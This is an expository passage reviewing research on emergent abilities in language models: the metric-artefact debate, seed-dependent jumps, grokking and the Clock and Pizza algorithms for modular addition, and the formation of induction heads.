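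Their vision experiments are more direct. They trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. Since both measures describe the same networks, the extra steepness can't come from the networks' internal organisation.

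A steep accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change. This doesn't explain why $p$ rises. It could rise smoothly because the network memorises more sums or because its carrying procedure becomes more reliable. Schaeffer's group write that nothing in their paper shows that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Objections to the smoother measures

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. The objection is fair if the aim is to grade the model as a calculator, but it has less force if the aim is to detect partial progress, since getting three digits out of four right is progress of some kind. However, edit distance doesn't show which skill has improved. A model could improve its score by learning how long the answer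 should be, or what the last digit is, without getting any closer to adding. A smooth curve might then combine an early improvement in one skill with a late jump in another.

They also note that the plots with extra test questions have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. There were only four models, and none had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the data can't show whether accuracy rose smoothly or abruptly across that 26-fold gap.

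Researchers also disagree about when to call a task emergent. Schaeffer's group used a score from BIG-Bench that divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). Berti and colleagues say the group set a cut-off of 100, which they consider too strict. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the score is only 8.5.

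The score is an odd measure of suddenness. Four models at 5%, 5.5%, 6% and 90% would get 170, because the median step is now half a point. The start and end are the same as before and the last jump is only slightly bigger, but the score is 20 times higher. A straight line from 5% to 90% would get 3. A cut-off of 100 would mostly select tasks that are almost perfectly flat before they jump. However, Schaeffer's group describe the score as only suggestive and do not state that cut-off when they define it. Their figure of 92% comes from Wei's hand-made list, so it doesn't depend on any cut-off.

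*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) criticises a different measure, the *Brier score*. For each question, this score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, even though neither model's output depends on the question.

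Schaeffer's group found that the LaMDA models' jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that improvement shouldn't count while a model still does worse than guessing. They suspect that the published scores were averages over the answer options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smaller ones would still lack the ability.

Loss on the correct answer has a similar weakness. Suppose a model learns that the answer should be a letter, and so raises the probability of the correct letter and of each of the three wrong ones from 0.01 to 0.2. Its loss falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but it still can't choose between the options. Du's group cite earlier work in which the predictions for correct and incorrect options improved together and diverged only towards the end of training. This also weakens Wei and colleagues' finding that loss improves on six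 BIG-Bench tasks while accuracy stays flat.

A measure that gives partial credit can still change sharply. Some defenders of emergence cite jumps in translation scores under BLEU, which gives credit for word sequences that match a reference translation. But BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it has no four-word sequence. Schaeffer's group simulated BLEU and found that small changes in the error rate caused large changes in the score.

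So the choice of measure can create or hide a jump. A smooth measure is informative only if it tracks the ability being tested.

### A threshold in the training loss

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Du's group produced some of the best evidence that thresholds can remain when the measure changes. They plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. The group trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

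On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the outset as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then rose. These four are MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), a Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in both English and Chinese translation. Because the four are similar, their shared threshold is less surprising than it would be for unrelated tasks. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one with the same loss.

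For the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option, which is continuous. It also remained under the Brier score once they compared scores with the guessing baseline. This is good evidence that the flat stretch isn't an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

But the curve bends rather than jumps. Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt, whereas Du's group write that performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold. This fits only one of the two parts of Wei's idea of emergence, because the ability is absent above a certain loss but doesn't arrive all at once.

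The training loss also measures behaviour, since it is an average over the model's predictions. It could reach 2.2 just as a new mechanism forms, or as the model finishes learning easier things and a harder skill begins to improve. It does not always predict ability, either. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and others in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on downstream tasks. Networks with similar losses can therefore work differently.

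### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Most scaling plots show one trained model at each size, but training involves chance because a *random seed* sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the same training hundreds of times at each size, changing only the seed (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025, revised February 2026).

They trained small transformers to count and to add, with 250 models of each size for counting and 200 for addition. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the models wrote their answers backwards and were given hints about which digits line up. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models able to handle the longer numbers, others mostly failing, and few in between.

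As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher with one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seed.

Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. If a researcher trains one model at each size, there is a 54% chance that the results will switch exactly once, from failure to success, as size increases. The plot would suggest a critical size even though the chance of success rose in equal steps.

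This doesn't explain one abrupt change in the addition experiments. The smallest models never handled longer numbers, and two separate clusters suddenly appeared when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The change occurred well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the point where a single curve jumps may be a poor guide to how large a network needs to be.

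Zhao's group also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters, so exact-match scoring alone did not produce them. Schaeffer's formula does not predict this, because it turns one smooth quantity into another and cannot by itself split identical training runs into two groups.

Fully training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao's group took models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and resumed training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They report 80 restarts per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model. When 5% of the data was MMLU, nearly all the half-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the models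 scored around chance or better.

The "success" in this experiment is modest, because guessing among four options gives 25%. Much of the difference between the clusters comes from whether a model answers with a letter at all. In Du's experiments the models already scored 25% before the threshold, so the two studies describe different jumps in performance on the same exam. The comparison between Qwen sizes is also imperfect, because the larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two.

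In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on English grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data could be formed either by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second, which is correct, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". On such sentences, a model scores 100% if it follows the second rule and 0% if it follows the first. Among six-layer models with the same training data, most scored 100% but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently.

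Behavioural tests can't do much more than this one, which separates two rules that ordinary questions can't distinguish, just as longer sums can separate a memorised table from a general procedure. It doesn't show how a network carries out the rule, or whether all the models that score 100% do so in the same way. Other researchers have traced some seed-dependent jumps to particular attention patterns, whereas Zhao's group compared only scores and losses.

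### Averages over thousands of models

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei's group described. Scores changed continuously with model size, sometimes in waves. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three of the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this "gradual" emergence.

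The result helps correct claims based on a few well-known models, but it is weak evidence that individual models improve gradually. The leaderboard mixes models with different training data and architectures, and if each family jumped at a different size, the average would still rise smoothly. This happens in Zhao's addition models at a single size step, where the average moves a little while individual runs move from one cluster to the other. Sun and Wang also fitted smooth curves to the scores, which tends to round off any sharp step.

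### A sharp threshold for memorised facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, produced sharp thresholds in recall under controlled conditions. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. With the mixture held fixed, the smaller models recalled almost none of the biographical details, but past a critical size, recall rose rapidly to more than 60%.

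The proportion of biographies in the data had a threshold too. In a version with 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The transitions also appeared in the loss, so exact-match scoring didn't create them.

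Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for limited capacity. In simplified form, let $r$ be the share of biographies in the data. Let $v$ be the reduction in loss on biographies from spending one more unit of capacity on them, and $w$ the reduction in loss on web text from spending it there. Biographies are worth learning only if

$$r\,v > (1-r)\,w.$$

With $v = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, the threshold is $r = 1/3$. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so its $w$ is lower. If $w$ falls to 0.25, the threshold falls to 1/5. A model just below the threshold gains nothing by storing biographies, but just above it, storing them is the best use of spare capacity. The full theory predicts that the critical share falls as a power of model size, and experiments on synthetic biographies and on facts from Wikipedia support this.

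These experiments also address the previous section's objection to "scale", because they vary model size and data separately. Each is a proper control parameter here, and crossing its critical value produces an abrupt change.

However, the models learned a list of separate facts. Each person's five attributes are random and independent, so no general rule could predict one person's birth city from other people's. A model that recalls the biographies must have stored them, and no description of what it knows could be much shorter than the list itself. The theory implies that training allocates capacity differently on the two sides of the threshold, which is a real internal change. But it is not the kind of reorganisation that Krakauer and colleagues require, in which a few coarse-grained variables make the details unnecessary.

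Gu's group found similar thresholds when they replaced the biographies with a task that does have a rule, calculating the slope of a line through two points. A model might learn that rule or a large set of shortcuts, and the threshold alone wouldn't show which it had learned.

Performance can therefore jump without the reorganisation that would make an ability emergent in the strict sense, and reorganisation can occur while performance changes smoothly. Zhao's addition models show how a gradual average can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail, though this evidence comes only from the models' behaviour. Direct evidence comes from Rajpal and Goodman's small network, whose error fell steadily while measures of its internal state followed different time courses.

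## Modular addition: a sudden jump and two algorithms

Three hours after 11 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock, because 11 + 3 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. This is addition *modulo* 12, and 12 is the *modulus*. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs to add.

The task suits research on networks because a small network can learn it and researchers can test every possible question. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5. In effect, the network gets a square table with many blank cells and has to fill them in.

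### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on some of the cells in tables of this kind and tested them on the rest. Their most extreme example was division modulo 97, with half the pairs in the training set. The network got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps. It improved little on the test pairs until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this late generalisation *grokking*.

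All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this jump. The loss on the test pairs is a continuous measure, and it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that on one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held about 25–30% of the table, removing each further percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget.

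### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network does after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for addition modulo 113. It generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The researchers knew exactly which pairs the network had seen, so its test accuracy near 100% already rules out a simple table of memorised sums. Even if the network had also learned that order doesn't matter, such a table would cover only about 30% of the test pairs, those that appeared in the training set in reverse order.

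The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $k = 1$, the numbers go round the circle once in order. With $k = 14$, each step covers 14/113 of a full turn. The network stores the angle as its cosine and sine, and adds two angles with the standard identities:

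$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The identities require multiplication. Attention heads can do this because they multiply the information they move by weights that depend on the input. In this network, two of the four heads compute such products and the other two amplify the circles.

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, and the candidate with the highest score is its answer. Leaving out the weighting of the frequencies, the score is

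$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns, so every term is at its maximum when $c$ is the right answer.

A sum with modulus 7 is small enough to do by hand. Take 4 + 5, which should give 2. With $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart. The number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give:

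- cosine of the sum: (−0.90)(−0.22) − (−0.43)(−0.97) ≈ −0.22
- sine of the sum: (−0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the position of the number 2. There is no separate step for the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the start. The scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
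| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to find the right answer, but the answers 1 and 3 have fairly close scores. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. This matters more with a modulus of 113, where frequency 14 alone gives an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer a score of −0.990. The main network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

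### Evidence for the mechanism

The network produces about 1.4 million scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of their variation. Of the 512 units in the multilayer perceptron, 433 each closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the formula, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy didn't change.

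The ablations are the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%. Other ablations tested ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

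This comes close to the standard that Krakauer and colleagues set for emergence. The network has more than 200,000 weights, but once ten coarse-grained variables are known, its other details don't help to predict which answer it gives. Those details do help to predict the exact scores, because the cosines don't account for 5% of the variation in them. The circles are also a clear case of a new internal "alphabet", since nobody built angles into the network or its training data.

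### Changes before the jump

A progress measure tracks a mechanism while it is forming. Nanda's group defined two, using the five frequencies of the finished network to examine earlier checkpoints:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after discarding everything except the five frequencies from the scores. It is low if the general mechanism works well by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those five frequencies. It is low if the network can answer the training pairs from memory.

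Training fell into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Progress measures | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| Forming the general circuit | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | Both stay flat |
| Removing the memorised solution | 9,400–14,000 | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | Test loss drops suddenly |

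For 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses barely changed while the network moved from memorisation to a general method. The jump in test performance came after the new circuit had formed.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this analysis, explains the delay. The memorised solution also produces scores for pairs it has never seen, and this noise at first outweighs the general circuit's output. Suppose the noise adds 5 points to some wrong answer and the general circuit adds $g$ points to the right one. The network is wrong when $g$ is 4.9 and right when $g$ is 5.1, so accuracy can jump even though $g$ grows steadily. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. This fairly describes the start and the end, but the jump in test accuracy is a poor guide to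 when the transition happened.

The pace of the internal change varied. The trend in the restricted loss changed when the test loss began to drop, and the overall size of the weights fell sharply in the last phase. So the general circuit formed slowly, but the network lost its memorised solution fairly quickly. The measures couldn't forecast the jump, because Nanda's group needed the finished network to define them and had no theory of how far they had to move before test accuracy would change.

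A delayed jump isn't a reliable sign of the mechanism either. Networks that trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, and they used versions of the same algorithm.

### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training replaces a memorised solution that already gets every training pair right. Their account relies on *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. The total loss is

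$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, more extreme scores would lower the task loss, but they require larger weights. A circuit is *efficient* if it gets large scores from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, whereas a general circuit handles new examples as it is. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit is therefore more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it. The shift comes late because the general circuit is slower to learn.

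To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. One had the right answers to both training and test questions, and the other had wrong answers to the test questions. Training adjusted only how much weight each table got. The simulation produced the usual grokking curve without containing any algorithm for addition. A real network can't acquire a table of answers it has never seen, so high test accuracy is still evidence against memorisation, but the shape of the curve adds little to it.

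They then tested four predictions, mostly on addition modulo 113:

- *Efficiency*: networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, needed larger weights to reach the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that used the general circuit did not.
- *Ungrokking*: they took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. Below a critical size, test accuracy fell sharply to near zero, even though the network saw nothing new that contradicted what it had learned.
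- *Independence from weight decay*: the final accuracy after ungrokking was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried.
- *Semi-grokking*: near the critical size, the two circuits can end up evenly matched. At least 6 of 200 runs finished with middling test accuracy, 83% in one example. The theory allowed for this result but did not require it.

Ungrokking is particularly good evidence because nobody had reported it before the theory predicted it. The observed behaviour is only a fall in test accuracy at a certain dataset size, but it is evidence about mechanisms because the theory predicted where the fall would happen and what would not affect it.

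Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power's million-step run used none. Varma's group accept this and suggest that training has some other built-in tendency towards small weights. The networks that Nanda's group trained on modular addition grokked only with some form of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting), though randomly switching off units during training could replace weight decay.

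### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can add perfectly without using the *Clock*, their name for the algorithm that Nanda's group had recovered. They trained two networks on 80% of the pairs modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, every attention weight had the same fixed value, so its heads couldn't multiply one input by another. Both reached 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

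The network with fixed attention used a method that Zhong's group call the *Pizza*. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it finds the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 11 + 2, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 all give 1. The midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre, running from half past 12 to half past 6. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line, so the network can identify the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. Both ends of a line correspond to the same answer, and the network needs only absolute values to treat them alike, which are easier for it to compute than products.

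The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network uses several circles with different frequencies, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

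To find out what determines the algorithm, they varied the *attention rate*, which blends fixed attention (a rate of 0) with ordinary attention (a rate of 1). Networks usually learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher rate in wider networks. They suggest this is because widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. A network with a width of 1,024 and fully ordinary attention could still learn the Pizza, though it took several attempts to get one. Some networks seem to mix the two algorithms, and one that ended with the Clock showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training.

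Zhong's group call this a *representational* phase transition and consider it more like a phase transition in physics than a jump in performance is. The attention rate acts as a control parameter. When it crosses a boundary, the network's internal organisation changes, but accuracy is 100% on both sides, so a benchmark plot would be flat.

### Could the outputs have shown the difference?

*Gradient symmetricity* is one of the measurements that distinguish the algorithms. It compares how small changes in the internal representations of the first and second numbers affect the score for an answer. The two effects are the same in the Pizza, which depends only on the midpoint, but generally differ in the Clock. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the ordinary one. Measuring it requires access to the network's internals.

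The other measurement doesn't. For a single frequency, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every candidate $c$, so it doesn't change which candidate wins, but it does change the size of the winning score. With modulus 7 and $k = 1$, four sums that equal 2 give:

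| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

*Distance irrelevance* uses this. It groups the pairs by the difference $a - b$, measures the spread of the correct answers' scores within each group, and divides the average spread by the spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the two numbers largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Zhong's group treat this measure, which uses only the network's outputs, as the decisive sign of a Pizza.

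Nanda's group calculated even the two progress measures from the scores, by splitting the scores for all pairs into frequencies. The five key frequencies stand out in the scores as well as in the weights. Someone with the complete scores from each checkpoint could therefore have followed the hidden progress without seeing the weights. Log-probabilities would work about as well, since they differ from the scores only by a constant for each question.

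How much behavioural evidence can show depends on how much of the behaviour researchers record. The full scores can separate the Clock from the Pizza, which the answers alone can't do. However, researchers only knew which pattern to look for in the scores because they had already studied the insides of similar networks. The scores are also less helpful when the algorithm is unfamiliar. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met Zhong's strict test for circular representations. The others arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong's group left the algorithms of these networks for future work. A low distance irrelevance suggests a Pizza, but a high one could come from a Clock or from an algorithm nobody has described.

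### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several weak clues can together identify a number. For example, several positive whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

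A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't split into factors like this. McCracken's group propose that the network uses an approximate version, in which each unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few frequencies together leave only one. On this view, multiplying and taking midpoints are two ways to compute the same kind of partial information about the answer.

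Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they report that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks all fit this pattern. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that, at least half the time, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for the correct answer to outscore every other answer by 10% of the maximum score. The networks in the five main runs by Nanda's group used three to five frequencies.

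Whether these networks use one algorithm or two depends on the coarse-graining. The broader description covers more networks and predicts their answers, while the narrower ones also predict how the scores change with the difference between the inputs. Both can be correct effective theories, so the claim that these networks use different algorithms is incomplete without a level of description.

Looking inside a network doesn't always settle how it works, either. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the Clock to other mathematical groups, including rearrangements of a list. McCracken and colleagues report that a later team examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

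### What may not carry over to language models

In all these experiments, a symbol always stood for the same number, so the network could give it a permanent place on a circle. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts such as "ab = c", drawn from addition modulo 3 to 10 and from the symmetries of regular polygons. Here the letters instead changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the network had to work out each letter's role from the other facts in the sequence.

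Accuracy on questions that the network couldn't answer by copying stayed low and then rose abruptly, much as in grokking on closely related arithmetic. But Todd and colleagues found a very different mechanism, which used symbolic rules instead of circles. For example, one rule identifies the letter that acts as zero, and another eliminates answers that other facts have ruled out. The researchers identified the rules by writing sequences that each rule could solve, and then used activation patching to find the parts of the network responsible. One attention head did most of the copying. Patching it raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head's effect exceeded 0.08.

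Grokking may be rare in language models, because it depends on repeating limited data, and these models train on so much text that they see much of it only a few times. When Nanda's group trained a network on five-digit addition with fresh sums at every step, training and test loss fell together, in several bumps, most of which occurred when the network learned another digit of the answer. With only 700 examples to repeat, the network grokked. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and required a non-standard training set-up.

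Varma's explanation also assumes that two distinct groups of circuits compete, one that memorises and one that generalises, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else at once, and Varma's group expect the circuits for these to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Gains from many such circuits could overlap, making each one hard to see in the overall loss.

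Nanda's group did a lot of manual work to analyse a tiny network with only 12,769 possible inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so nobody can split its scores for all of them into frequencies. The group suggests that applying the approach to much larger models will require automated analysis, or progress measures that don't depend on the task.

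## Attention patterns that form when a skill appears

Anyone with a copy of a language model can see how its attention heads distribute their weight over a text. Much of the research on what changes inside a model as it gains a skill has therefore looked at attention. The best-known example concerns repetition.

### Induction heads

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and must predict the next one. If the pattern is repeating, the answer is C. An *induction head* is an attention head that produces this answer with help from a head in an earlier layer:

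1. The earlier head, called a *previous-token head*, puts nearly all its weight on the token just before each position and adds that token's identity to the position's list of numbers. The third position holds C, and its list now also records that B came before it.
2. The induction head compares the current token, B, with what the earlier head added at each position. The match is at the third position, so most of the weight goes there.
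3. The induction head copies the token at that position, C, to the output, which raises C's probability.

The procedure works whatever A, B and C are, so it is a rule rather than a table of common phrases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help predict the second half, so a model that predicts it well must be using the first half. Repeated random tokens are therefore a good behavioural test for the rule, although they don't show which parts of the network carry it out.

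Olsson's group followed 34 transformers through training. Their *in-context learning score* is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which measures how much the model benefits from the extra context. In models with more than one layer, the benefit was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A benefit of 0.4 means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump. For large models, this window came 1–2% of the way through training.

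All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because the loss is continuous. The models' mistakes also fit the mechanism. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A head's weight on a position depends on how well a *query*, computed at the current position, matches a *key*, computed at the other one. In the modified design, each key is a blend of the position's own key and the one before it:

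$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. This does the job of the previous-token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models, which had otherwise never gained much from context, now did so, and deeper models improved earlier than before.

Olsson's group considered whether the models were instead learning to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one of several results. The modified one-layer models count against this explanation, since they have no second layer to combine with the first. Ablations also showed that induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models. The group had no ablations for its full-size models and describes the evidence there as correlational.

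The small models come fairly close to meeting Krakauer and colleagues' standard. "Repeat whatever followed this token last time" is a short rule that can be stated without referring to weights, and the heads that implement it account for most of what these models gain from context. But the rule may not describe everything the heads do, because Olsson's group found that some of them also match passages that are only loosely similar.

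### Gradual parts and a sudden ability

An ability can appear suddenly even if no single part of the network changes suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by an unlabelled image of the same kind as one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, as the network chose between the two labels it had seen, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

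Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads, and their contributions added up. Accuracy was about 98% both with only the strongest head left on and with only that head turned off, because in the second case the others made up for it. Someone who ablated one head at a time would therefore have concluded that none of them mattered much. This is a serious weakness of the method when a network has redundant components.

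Barez and colleagues interpret this experiment as showing that many gradually changing heads can together produce a sharp transition. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Singh and colleagues trained networks with just one active head in the second layer, performance still jumped, only later. They trace the jump to three smaller circuits that develop smoothly and depend on one another. To separate the circuits, they held chosen activations at fixed values throughout training and watched how the rest developed. One of these circuits copies the label to the output, a step that researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

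The same arithmetic that makes exact-match scores steep could explain this jump. If the ability's strength is the product of the strengths of its three parts, it stays low until all three are well developed and then climbs quickly. But here the multiplication happens inside the network, so a smoother score won't remove the jump.

Smooth parts don't rule out a phase transition, however. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analyse a single-layer network that learns to copy the previous token, the first step of the induction procedure. For a text of $L$ tokens, the head's attention pattern is a table $G$ with $L^2$ entries. They approximate it with two numbers:

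$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

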